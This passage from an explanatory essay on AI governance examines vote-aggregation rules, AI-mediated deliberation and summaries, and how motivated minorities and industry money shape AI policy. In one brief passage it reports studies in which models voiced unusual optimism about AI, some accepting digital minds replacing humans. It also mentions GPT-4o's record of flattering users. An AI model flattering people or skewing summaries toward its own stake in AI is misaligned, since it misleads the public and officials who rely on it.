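| Groups weighted by square root of size | 72.5% | 70% | 1 |
| Support in the least favourable group (Remesh) | 20% | 70% | 2 |
| Product of the groups' support (Polis) | 0.18 | 0.49 | 2 |

Bridging protects a minority that votes together. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the nonprofit behind Polis, even one small group united against a comment can keep its score low. This is valuable if the majority wants to put most of a risk on the minority. It also gives the minority something close to a veto, which favours whatever is already happening. If 100 people in a group of 1,000 insist on racing, a proposal to slow down can't score well, and without a decision the companies will keep racing.

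Multiplying the groups' agreement rates can give a minority more weight than taking the lowest rate does. In an example from Blair and colleagues, 60 people support a comment, and they are divided between a group of 70 and a group of 30. The minimum is highest when 60% of each group agrees. The product is highest when 30 people from each group agree, which is all of the small group but only 43% of the large one. Polis, which uses the product, can therefore rank a comment that most of the majority does not support above one that 60% of each group supports.

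Both rules also depend on how the platform draws the groups. If deaf users make up 3% of participants and vote like everyone else on most comments, the software won't identify them as a group, and their united opposition to a voice-only AI service will hardly affect its score. Blair and colleagues suggest using many divisions instead of one. In their pairwise disagreement rule, each pair of people who support a comment adds to its score in proportion to how often the two disagree on other comments, so two supporters who agree on everything else add nothing. In tests on French presidential elections and Polis data, missing votes affected the new rules much less than they affected Polis.

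None of these rules measures whether a comment is true. Suppose safety tests show that a model can help make a pathogen, and 90% of one group believes them but only 20% of another does. Multiplying the two gives the finding a score of 0.18, while "AI should benefit humanity" might score 0.9. Bridging is better suited to finding a policy that people can accept than to settling a fact that is unwelcome to one side. *Computing Consensus* (2026), a critical study of Polis, also points out that the people who build such tools are promoting a particular idea of democracy.

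### The model behind Community Notes

Community Notes applies bridging to claims of fact. Volunteers on the social network X write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Its core model doesn't sort people into groups, but estimates each rating as

rating ≈ μ + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

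where μ is the average rating over all notes, and *i*(rater) allows for raters who are generous or harsh with every note. The two *f* terms are positions on a scale of viewpoint, which the software works out from the ratings alone. If rater and note are on the same side, their product is positive and raises the expected rating. The remaining term, *i*(note), is the helpfulness that shared viewpoint cannot explain. In the version X first described in detail, a note generally needed an *i*(note) of at least 0.40 for publication.

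Suppose the two statements from the Polis example are notes, the large group is at +1 on the viewpoint scale and the small group at −1, μ is 0.2, and no rater is unusually generous or harsh. The note that 90% of the large group and 20% of the small group find helpful fits the formula with *i*(note) = 0.35 and *f*(note) = 0.35, since 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.9 and 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.35 = 0.2. X would not publish it. The note that 70% of both groups find helpful has *i*(note) = 0.5 and *f*(note) = 0, so X would publish it. The real software also penalises large values, more heavily for *i*(note) than for viewpoint, which makes a high score harder to reach.

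*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that this kind of checking by fellow users is effective at identifying poor information. But it misses a lot. In 2025 the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of the notes submitted to X never reached the public. Many had too few ratings, but an accurate note will also stay hidden if only one side accepts it.

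A single viewpoint scale also captures only the main division among raters. On X, that has tended to be between left and right, but Anthropic's survey of Americans found that most answers about AI differed little by party. Democrats and Republicans could both like a note that nearly everyone worried about AI rejects. A convener using this method would need to estimate the scale from opinions about AI, and might need several scales.

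### Paying for stronger votes

Majority voting counts someone with a slight preference the same as someone whose job is at stake. Asking people to rate how much they care doesn't fix this, because anyone can choose the highest rating. Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl developed, makes strong votes expensive. Everyone gets the same budget of credits to spend across several questions, and casting *n* votes on one question costs *n*² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit and ten cost 100.

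Suppose ten people with 100 credits each decide whether to release a model. Seven mildly favour release and each spend 4 credits on 2 votes, for 14 votes in total. Three expect to lose their jobs and each spend 64 credits on 8 votes, for 24 in total. The release loses by 24 to 14, although it would have won an ordinary vote by seven to three. The three opponents each have only 36 credits left for everything else on the ballot.

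The square matters because, if each vote cost one credit, the opponents would have won by 192 to 28, and people who cared about a single question would dominate it. With the square, the cost of one more vote rises roughly in line with the number already bought, so someone who cares twice as much has reason to buy about twice as many votes. In 2019 Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used the method, with 100 tokens each, to rank bills competing for limited money. A bill on equal pay came first.

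Quadratic voting helps minorities that care intensely about a question, provided they are willing to give up influence on other questions. It doesn't help a minority whose members care no more than other people. It also gives no extra weight to an unpopular view for being correct, since a person can be passionate and wrong, and a safety engineer who has found a dangerous flaw gets no more credits than anyone else. The rule also rewards coordination. One person who spends 100 credits on a question gets 10 votes, but 100 people who each spend 1 credit get 100 votes, so the method needs good protection against fake accounts.

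### The Habermas Machine

All these methods need someone to write the options first. A language model can write new ones by looking for common ground in what people have said. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

Participants worked in groups of up to five. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system then held a simulated election:

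1. One language model wrote a set of possible group statements.
2. Another predicted how each participant would rank them, based on that person's written opinion.
3. The software combined the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, which in a cycle of three options effectively ignores the narrowest majority.

The group members ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group voted again. A round took about 15 minutes.

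Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by people acting as mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The preference was fairly modest, at a little over 56%, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The AI's speed may be the more useful result, since it took seconds to do what took the human mediators minutes.

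The first statements gave minority views about as much weight as their numbers warranted, and the revised ones gave them more. The simulated election contributed most to the system's success, more than the writing did. This is good for auditing because the counting rule is explicit, and a convener could change it to give minorities more or less weight. But the election uses predicted votes, so if the model predicts less accurately for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English, their real preferences will count for less.

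The findings held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population. However, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) notes that this assembly had no fact-finding or expert testimony. The participants also didn't talk to one another. The system can therefore find a statement that everyone accepts because they all share the same mistake, and it has no particular way to get an unpopular truth accepted unless a participant raises it and persuades the others.

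Some critics object to aiming for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce it. AI facilitation may also discourage some people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a survey of 1,850 Germans in which respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, though they were reacting to the idea rather than to real AI statements.

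In January 2026, Tessler and colleagues considered how to extend the system beyond groups of five. They warn that a single statement for thousands of people could be short and bland, and that it would be hard to check whether the AI had invented some of the opinions behind it. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level.

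Layers can distort the result, though. If each layer followed a simple majority, a view could win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. Random seating makes that extremely unlikely, but a view that 30% of people hold would then have a majority at only about five of the 100 tables, and could disappear before the second layer. The Habermas Machine is designed to include minority views, so it may do better than a simple majority, but only a large trial could show by how much.

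Participants' time is another limit, since they still have to read, write and come back for another round. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would allow millions to take part, but each person would need to trust a model to argue and compromise as they would. Sending a representative also weakens one of the main reasons to deliberate, because people don't hear the arguments that might have changed their minds.

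### Several statements instead of one

When people disagree deeply, a single statement may hide much of their disagreement. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write several statements that together represent the range of views.

Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, so that each statement represents 20 people. Fish and colleagues wanted to guarantee that the process never ignores 20 people who agree with one another. More precisely, if all 20 would give some possible statement at least a certain rating, then at least one of them must be assigned a statement that they rate at least that highly.

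The process finds the statement whose 20 strongest supporters give it the highest minimum rating, assigns it to those 20 people, and repeats this with everyone who remains. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose 20 people would all give some unwritten statement at least 4 out of 5, but were all assigned statements they rate below 4. When the process assigned a statement to the first of them, all 20 were still available, so it could have chosen the unwritten statement. It must therefore have chosen a statement that everyone assigned to it rated at least 4. That includes the first person, which contradicts the assumption that all 20 rated their assigned statements below 4.

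The proof assumes that the AI always finds the best statement and predicts ratings perfectly. To test a real model, Fish and colleagues collected 100 Americans' opinions on abortion policy and used the model to produce five statements. They then matched each statement to 20 people from a new sample of 100 Americans. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

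With five statements, the guarantee protects only views supported by at least 20% of people. In a worldwide consultation, a view held by 19% would have about 1.5 billion supporters and no guaranteed place. A longer list would include smaller groups, but fewer officials would read it. An unpopular truth also needs enough believers to get a place, but it doesn't need the majority to agree. It therefore does better than under bridging, where the majority's rejection would give it a low score.

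Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words in a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, giving each view equal space would be misleading, so their rule gives the majority's view nine tenths of the words. They also prove that the guarantee weakens gradually, rather than failing altogether, when the AI makes mistakes. Their GPT-4o-based system did better than four alternatives on drug reviews and opinions from a Polis deliberation.

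A convener that doesn't trust AI to write statements on participants' behalf can select from their own comments instead. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways of doing this, and points out that a selection can represent everyone fairly and still be repetitive. Both approaches summarise opinion but don't produce a decision. A government might learn from five statements about the pace of AGI development that a fifth of people want a pause, but somebody still has to choose between the five.

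### What AI summaries leave out

Officials can't read a million comments, so they will probably rely on AI summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on Americans' opinions about ten subjects. For two of those subjects, it also examined minority views, using 1,000 opinions on each. It scored how well a summary represented each person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

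People who thought their opinion differed from most Americans' got lower scores. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. When software identified unusual opinions instead, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Random groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance can't explain the pattern. The 0.08 gap is slightly larger than the difference in overall quality between the best and worst models. The exact figures are uncertain because a smaller model trained on human ratings did the scoring, and its scores matched people's ratings only moderately well.

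Most people who felt they were in a minority did not hold unusual opinions. Many were unsure and wrote that they needed more data. One person who did hold an unusual opinion, that tariffs encourage useful conversations about race, did not feel in the minority. Summaries tended to neglect both the people who felt in a minority and those with unusual opinions. This is worrying for AGI, where uncertainty is a reasonable position and an early warning may come from one person with an odd argument. Summaries improved as the models were given more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

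A model's leanings could narrow the result further. Using the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, The Economist found that frontier models often express more extreme values than the average person. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 questions from the same survey to four models in English and in two written forms of Chinese. The answers varied more by language than by model. A convener who writes the model's instructions in another language might therefore get a different summary of the same comments.

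Models' answers also lean in particular directions on AI itself. *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which models such as GPT-4 gave much more optimistic answers about human-level AI than people did. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) describes an exploratory test, costing less than $20, in which newer models' answers were fairly accepting of digital minds replacing biological humans, although some would recommend pausing AI development if economic growth became extremely fast.

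These studies measured the views models express when asked for their own. They don't show that those views bias summaries of other people's opinions, and a model that expresses favourable views of AI could still accurately summarise the public's dislike of it. But the risk is serious enough to test for before anyone uses a model to summarise opinion on whether to build AGI.

### How to audit the result

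The simplest check on a vote is to publish the data and code so that outsiders can repeat the count and try other reasonable rules. If pausing wins under every rule, the choice of rule hardly matters. If it wins only under Polis's rule of multiplying agreement rates across groups, and only when the software divides people into three groups rather than four, the convener should not announce that the public wants a pause. Publishing complete voting records can reveal who people are, so an independent auditor may need to hold the sensitive ones.

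AI summaries need different tests because nobody can recount them by hand. Suppose a consultation receives 700 comments in favour of slower development and 300 in favour of faster. An auditor could have the model summarise two samples of these comments, one with 210 for slower development and 90 for faster, and the other with the numbers swapped. The summaries should show roughly equal majorities on opposite sides. If the model describes opinions in the first sample as mixed but reports that most people in the second want faster development, it is biased. The auditor could also add a few comments that make a rare but important argument and check whether the summary includes it.

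Participants can check the results too. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people how the system predicts they would rank each statement, so they can correct any mistakes. A convener could also ask a new sample of people whether the final statements represent them, as Fish and colleagues did. Approval alone isn't enough, because people may like a statement that flatters them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends judging these systems by the quality of the deliberation rather than by users' satisfaction.

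Bachmann and colleagues hope that regulators will eventually turn the formal conditions of voting theory into standard audit measures. One candidate is the condition that extra support for a proposal should never make it lose. Standard measures would make it easier to compare systems and harder for a company to choose only the tests it passes.

The convener should also publish its aggregation rule before anyone votes. Otherwise it could count the same votes in several ways and announce whichever result it preferred, and an auditor who repeated the published count would find nothing wrong.

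## How can a motivated minority come to speak for everyone?

Even an honest count covers only the people who took part. In a petition, a protest or an open consultation, many of them belong to a motivated minority, a small group that cares far more about the issue than most people and is much more likely to take part. Its members can easily seem to speak for the whole public, sometimes without meaning to.

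### What public attention has changed

Petitions are the easiest way to show concern about AI, and have had the least visible effect. In March 2023 an open letter asked developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer stopped. In October 2025 the nonprofit behind the letter, the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Over 100,000 people signed this statement, but the developers continued their work.

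Protesters have had similar results when they asked companies to stop altogether. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter spent about a month on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and the company kept building. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites protests and booing at graduation ceremonies as signs of public anxiety, and argues that governments and companies should channel that anxiety into representative consultation. Rose helped run Meta's consultations, so he is partly defending his own work, but it is true that officials can't tell from a march what the marchers would accept.

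Lawsuits have changed more, because a court can force a company to respond to a single family. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement gave the authors no say over future training, since the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal.

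Voters had their clearest success in November 2026, when opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot votes, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The votes took place in ten states. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among voters' concerns. Such a vote can block a data centre in one county, but it doesn't stop the developer from building in another. Enough of these votes, though, would make computing power scarcer and more expensive.

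*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres also helped shape key races between candidates. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his state Senate race after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

### Broad agreement, little attention

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults in late September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8% said it was developing too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, so there is little doubt about which view is more common.

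The same public gives AI a low priority. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last of 13 issues. The poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns for AI regulation. The result is more believable because the organisation would surely have preferred a higher ranking. In January, a larger survey by Blue Rose Research (2026) had ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year.

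These rankings measure salience, or how much an issue matters to people when they vote. They may understate AI's influence, because a voter who worries about jobs or electricity bills may be worrying partly about AI. They still help explain why politicians can ignore a large majority. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters whose views match the AP-NORC poll, so that 64,000 think AI is moving too fast and 8,000 too slowly. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second would change their vote over AI, a candidate who promises to slow it gains 640 votes and loses 800.

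Voters who do care have no obvious party to reward either. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

A motivated group can claim to speak for a large majority that isn't paying attention. The 64% who say "too fast" could want a pause, stricter testing or just fewer chatbots in schools. A campaign can cite them in support of its own detailed bill, and most of them will never find out what the bill contains.

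### Olson's argument

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake so often beat large groups with a little at stake each. When a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing. A self-interested person therefore joins only if

*p* × *b* > *c*

where *b* is the person's own benefit from success, *p* is how much the person's contribution raises the chance of success, and *c* is what it costs.

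Suppose a year's delay to a new model would be worth $50 to each of 100 million households and would cost five developers $500 million each. The households would gain $5 billion and the developers would lose $2.5 billion, so the delay is worthwhile overall. But if one household's letter raises the chance of a delay by one in a million, the letter is worth a two-hundredth of a cent to that household. A $10 million campaign that cuts the chance of a delay by ten percentage points is worth $50 million to a developer.

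A small group, such as five companies, can also notice when a member isn't paying its share, whereas 100 million households cannot. Olson thought large groups usually organise only when they can offer members something that outsiders don't get, as a trade union does with insurance or legal help. Class-action lawsuits solve the problem similarly. The authors who sued Anthropic didn't each need to hire a lawyer, because their lawyers expected to be paid out of the settlement.

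Taken strictly, Olson's theory predicts less public action than we see. Hardly anyone would sign a petition, or even vote, if people acted only when they expected to gain from it. People also act out of duty or anger, or because they enjoy the company. In the 1960s Ralph Nader turned a diffuse interest in safer cars into federal law with the help of a book and a scandal over General Motors' attempts to discredit him. But duty and anger move some people much more than others, so these motives don't make participants representative of everyone else.

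### How 1% can win a vote

Suppose a city of a million people holds an open online vote on whether to ban AI from its public services. A faction of 1%, or 10,000 people, wants the ban, and everyone else opposes it. Half of the faction votes, casting 5,000 votes for the ban. Only 0.5% of the other 990,000 people vote, casting 4,950 against. The ban wins by 50 votes, although 99% of the city opposes it.

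Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. If the faction makes up a fraction *s* of the population and takes part at a rate *f*, and everyone else takes part at a rate *r*, the faction wins when *s* × *f* > (1 − *s*) × *r*. Smaller factions need a larger difference in participation:

| Faction's share of the population | How many times likelier its members must be to take part |
|---|---|
| 1% | more than 99 |
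| 5% | more than 19 |
| 10% | more than 9 |
| 20% | more than 4 |

These figures assume that everyone outside the faction is opposed, which is the hardest case for it. If the other 4,950 voters instead split 60% to 40% against the ban, they cast 2,970 votes against and 1,980 for. The faction then has to make up only 990 votes, which it can do with about a tenth of its members.

A small rise in turnout would also reverse the faction's win. If participation among everyone else rises from 0.5% to 1%, they cast 9,900 votes and the ban loses by nearly two to one. A motivated minority therefore does best in votes that most people haven't heard of, so conveners have good reason to spend as much on publicity as on software.

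### Writing the question and staying to the end

A faction too small to win a vote on its own can still get what it wants if it writes the ballot question. The political scientists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled this in 1978. Suppose the typical voter wants a six-month pause in AI development and likes a pause less the further its length is from six months. If a no vote means no pause at all, this voter will accept any pause shorter than 12 months, because it is closer to six months than no pause would be. A faction that controls the ballot can therefore get either a one-month or an eleven-month pause from the same voters, and truthfully report that a majority approved it.

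The people who control the agenda can also leave a question out. Most companies that consulted the public about AI asked how a chatbot should behave, not whether to build the next model. Participants couldn't reject the next model, so the companies didn't need to persuade them to want it.

A faction can also gain control of a forum more slowly, by staying while other members leave. Suppose 1,000 people join a weekly online forum on AI policy, and 50 of them belong to a faction. Each week, 20% of the remaining ordinary members drop out, but only 2% of the remaining faction members do. After 15 weeks, about 33 ordinary members and 37 faction members are left. The faction now has a majority when the forum makes its recommendations, although it began with 5% of the members and recruited nobody.

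Conveners tend to make this worse by scheduling the important decisions last. They could instead hold votes early, set a short timetable, or pay participants to stay, as many citizens' assemblies do.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 a fairly small group of ChatGPT users got OpenAI to reverse a decision within days. OpenAI had removed the older GPT-4o for most users when it launched GPT-5. Many had come to rely on GPT-4o for work or companionship, and they protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI then restored the model for paying customers.

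Lai (2026), in *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between August 6 and 14. They came from only 381 accounts. The ten busiest accounts wrote 28.1% of the posts, and one wrote 79, while more than half posted once. The campaign was larger than this sample, since people also protested in other languages and on other sites. But anyone who judged its size by the number of posts would have overestimated how many people wrote them.

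In about 27% of the posts, users expressed a personal attachment to the model, and in 13% they described depending on it for tasks such as creative work. The protest was also about choice. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language about coercion, such as "forced", 51.6% also discussed users' rights, compared with 14.9% of posts with little or no such language. Lai treats this difference as suggestive because 31 posts is a small sample.

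The second campaign failed. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The #keep4o community (2026) demanded the model's return, an apology, and the public release of its weights. It threatened mass subscription cancellations, but OpenAI retired the model anyway.

The campaign fairly objected that the 0.1% figure was misleading, because OpenAI had counted roughly 800 million users, most of whom could not use GPT-4o without paying. By the campaign's own figure, 0.1% is about 800,000 people. If 5% of users had access, those 800,000 made up 2% of the people who could choose the model, which is 20 times the share OpenAI announced but still a small minority. If all 800,000 had paid $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost about $190 million a year, which it could afford.

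The campaign's own statistics were worse. It cited its own survey of 604 people as evidence that losing GPT-4o would particularly harm disabled users, but the campaign's most devoted members had the most reason to answer. It also cited Lai as proof that users who lose a choice are twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai had compared posts that already carried the campaign's hashtag, so the study can't show how likely users were to join. OpenAI could have settled the question about disabled users by surveying a random sample of GPT-4o users.

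When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August, people who disliked it lost nothing, because they could keep using GPT-5. But OpenAI says that feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which became the models most people used. A group that campaigned to keep one model therefore helped decide how its successors would talk to everyone. Some users may have welcomed a warmer chatbot, but GPT-4o had a record of flattery, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it asked a representative group before following the campaigners' preferences.

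The campaign may also have reached the United Nations. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, reports that #Keep4o appears in the database of written submissions to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* doesn't mention it, so the report is unconfirmed. If the submission exists, it was one of about 1,600, according to the opening session in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Being listed in the database would show only that somebody sent a document, not that any government or GPT-4o's other users agreed with it.

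### Facebook's 30% threshold

Facebook tried to protect itself from small groups by requiring a high turnout. From 2009, it promised a user vote on any proposed policy change that drew more than 7,000 comments. The result would bind the company only if more than 30% of active users took part.

In late 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish these votes. The proposal drew enough comments to trigger a vote. About 669,000 people took part, and 88% opposed the company's changes. But Facebook had roughly a billion users, so a binding result needed about 300 million votes, nearly 450 times the turnout. Facebook treated the result as advice and ended the voting system.

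Fewer than one user in a thousand had voted, so the voters could hardly claim to speak for the rest. Facebook had no better claim, because it treated everyone who hadn't noticed the vote as if they had left the decision to the company. The two thresholds also worked badly together. Forcing a vote took only 7,000 comments from a billion users (0.0007%), which a small privacy campaign could easily gather, but winning the vote was practically impossible.

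Facebook could have found out what its users wanted by polling a few thousand of them at random. If 88% of them had also opposed the changes, the company would have had to admit it was overruling its users. Instead, the 30% rule let it say the vote didn't count.

### Croatian Wikipedia

Between about 2011 and 2020, a group of administrators and editors controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia and used it to promote a nationalist version of history. Articles played down the crimes of the Ustaša, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War and murdered tens of thousands of people at the Jasenovac concentration camp. A 2021 assessment by the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, confirmed that the group had distorted articles and abused its control of the site.

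Anyone could edit the encyclopaedia, but only a few hundred people did so regularly, and far fewer were administrators, who could block other editors. Editors elected new administrators, so a group with the power to block could change the electorate by driving out its opponents.

Suppose 40 of 100 regular voters belong to a faction, and its administrators drive out three opponents a month, by blocking them or annoying them into leaving. After seven months, 39 opponents remain and the faction has a majority. It can then win votes on the rules as well as on the articles. New readers who object face rules that are against them, and the people who would have supported them have left.

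Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian have their own Wikipedias, which Croatian speakers can largely read, and no similar group took control of those. Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Benjamin Mako Hill compared the four sites and suggest that a community is more vulnerable if it is a valuable target, if it opens few administrative positions to newcomers in its early years, and if it relies more on personal relationships than on formal rules.

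Outsiders eventually ended the takeover. Newspapers had reported the problem in 2013, and Croatia's education minister had advised pupils not to use the site, but the group kept control for years. In late 2020 the wider Wikimedia community banned a leading administrator from all its projects, and others later lost their powers. A public body that steered AI would need a similar outside authority, because members whom a faction had driven out could no longer vote against it.

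### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two political networks with money from the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 seats in the 2026 congressional elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). They mostly used super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The networks spent most of the money before November (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

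Leading the Future, the larger network, wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. A million people would each have to give $50 to match Andreessen and Horowitz, which is roughly the problem Olson described.

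Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and has support from Anthropic. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced $20 million for a related nonprofit in February. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, while Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

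The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where each party chooses its candidates and relatively few people vote. By Sledge's count, $21.3 million of this went to supporting or opposing a single candidate, Bores, who was running for Congress in New York. Stan gives a slightly higher total, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores but did not get a friendlier candidate, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

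Because few voters give AI much weight, these groups can influence an election without discussing it. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement that praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative". It referred to investing in technology to beat China but never explicitly mentioned AI. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on it, and Gober won the nomination. Someone who voted for him because of the advertisement expressed no opinion about AI but may have helped elect an ally of the industry.

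The approach worked less well once voters were paying attention. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general election was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. According to Stan, Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

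The results in other close races were similar, though the available totals cover AI and cryptocurrency groups together. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the two industries' super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones.

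Super PACs can hide such losses by also backing candidates who would have won anyway. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, which the AI groups took as their model, claimed success in about 92% of its races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White finds that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

These safe bets may still buy influence. A member of Congress who had $500,000 of a super PAC's advertising in an easy race will probably return its donors' calls, and will know that the super PAC could support an opponent next time. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and still had just over $20 million afterwards. The next few votes on AI laws will be better evidence of whether the industry has captured Congress than its record in November.

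### When the minority deserves to win

An intense minority often has the most to lose, so counting everyone equally can give a bad result. Suppose a data centre would cost 10,000 neighbours $1,000 each in noise and higher bills, and save 990,000 other people $5 each. It would do $10 million of harm for about $5 million of benefit, but the neighbours would be outvoted if everyone voted for their own interests. If the neighbours filled every public meeting and stopped the project, the region would be better off. But if the saving were $20 each, the same campaign with the same turnout would protect the neighbours from $10 million of harm at a cost of almost $20 million to everyone else.

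Small groups are sometimes right before other people are. In October 1988 more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to demand faster access to experimental treatments. Many of them were dying, and some had learned enough about clinical trials to criticise the design of particular studies. The FDA widened access, and activists later joined the committees that oversaw the research. Their demands would probably have received much less attention in a public vote in 1988.

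The November votes on data centres have a similar history. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that Black environmental organisers had fought over pollution and electricity bills for years beforehand. They were a motivated minority, but a majority of their neighbours ended up on their side.

The #Keep4o campaigners can also argue that they were the people most affected. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation* points out that AI policy favours people with credentials and institutional backing, and that disabled and older users have few ways to be heard. If the convener dismisses everyone who participates as unrepresentative, such people will have no way to take part.

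### Telling capture from advocacy

Advocates try to persuade the people who decide, while a group that has captured a process makes the decision in the public's name. A group of any size, however angry or well funded, could be doing either. The group has captured the process if it controls the result and a cross-section of the affected public would still reject what it did after hearing its best arguments.

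Nobody can run that test for every dispute, but a convener can look for signs of honest advocacy. An honest group says whom it represents and who pays for its campaign, and its opponents can still take part and reopen the question later. When the stakes are high, the convener can present the group's case to a few hundred randomly chosen people and see whether they agree.

| Case | Who the group claimed to represent | Could opponents still take part? | Would an informed public agree? | Verdict |
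|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Users attached to it | Yes | Probably, since others could ignore it | Advocacy |
| Demand to release GPT-4o's weights, 2026 | Its users, and "humanity" | Yes | Unknown, and nobody could undo it | Advocacy for a decision that needs a wider public |
| Facebook's vote, 2012 | Nobody formally; Facebook treated silence as consent | Yes, but they could hardly win | Nobody asked a fair sample | Control by the convener |
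| Croatian Wikipedia | Readers of a neutral encyclopaedia | No, administrators blocked them | No | Capture |
| Super PAC advertisements that avoid AI | Voters with other concerns | Yes | Probably not, judging by polls on AI | Attempted capture |
| Votes against data centres, 2026 | Local residents | Yes | Majorities agreed | Advocacy |

The verdict on the super PACs is the most disputable. Their donors have a right to spend money on politics, and American law requires super PACs to disclose their donors. A supporter of Leading the Future could add that its case for a single national law is reasonable and that voters would accept it if they heard it. But some of the group's advertisements didn't make that case, which weakens this defence.

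Public First should pass the same test. Its aims are closer to what most people tell pollsters, but a frontier developer supports it, and the public hasn't chosen its specific proposals either. Fortune (2026) observes that a patchwork of state laws favours Anthropic and Public First's nonprofit, while a slow-moving Congress favours Leading the Future.

### Weighting and quorums

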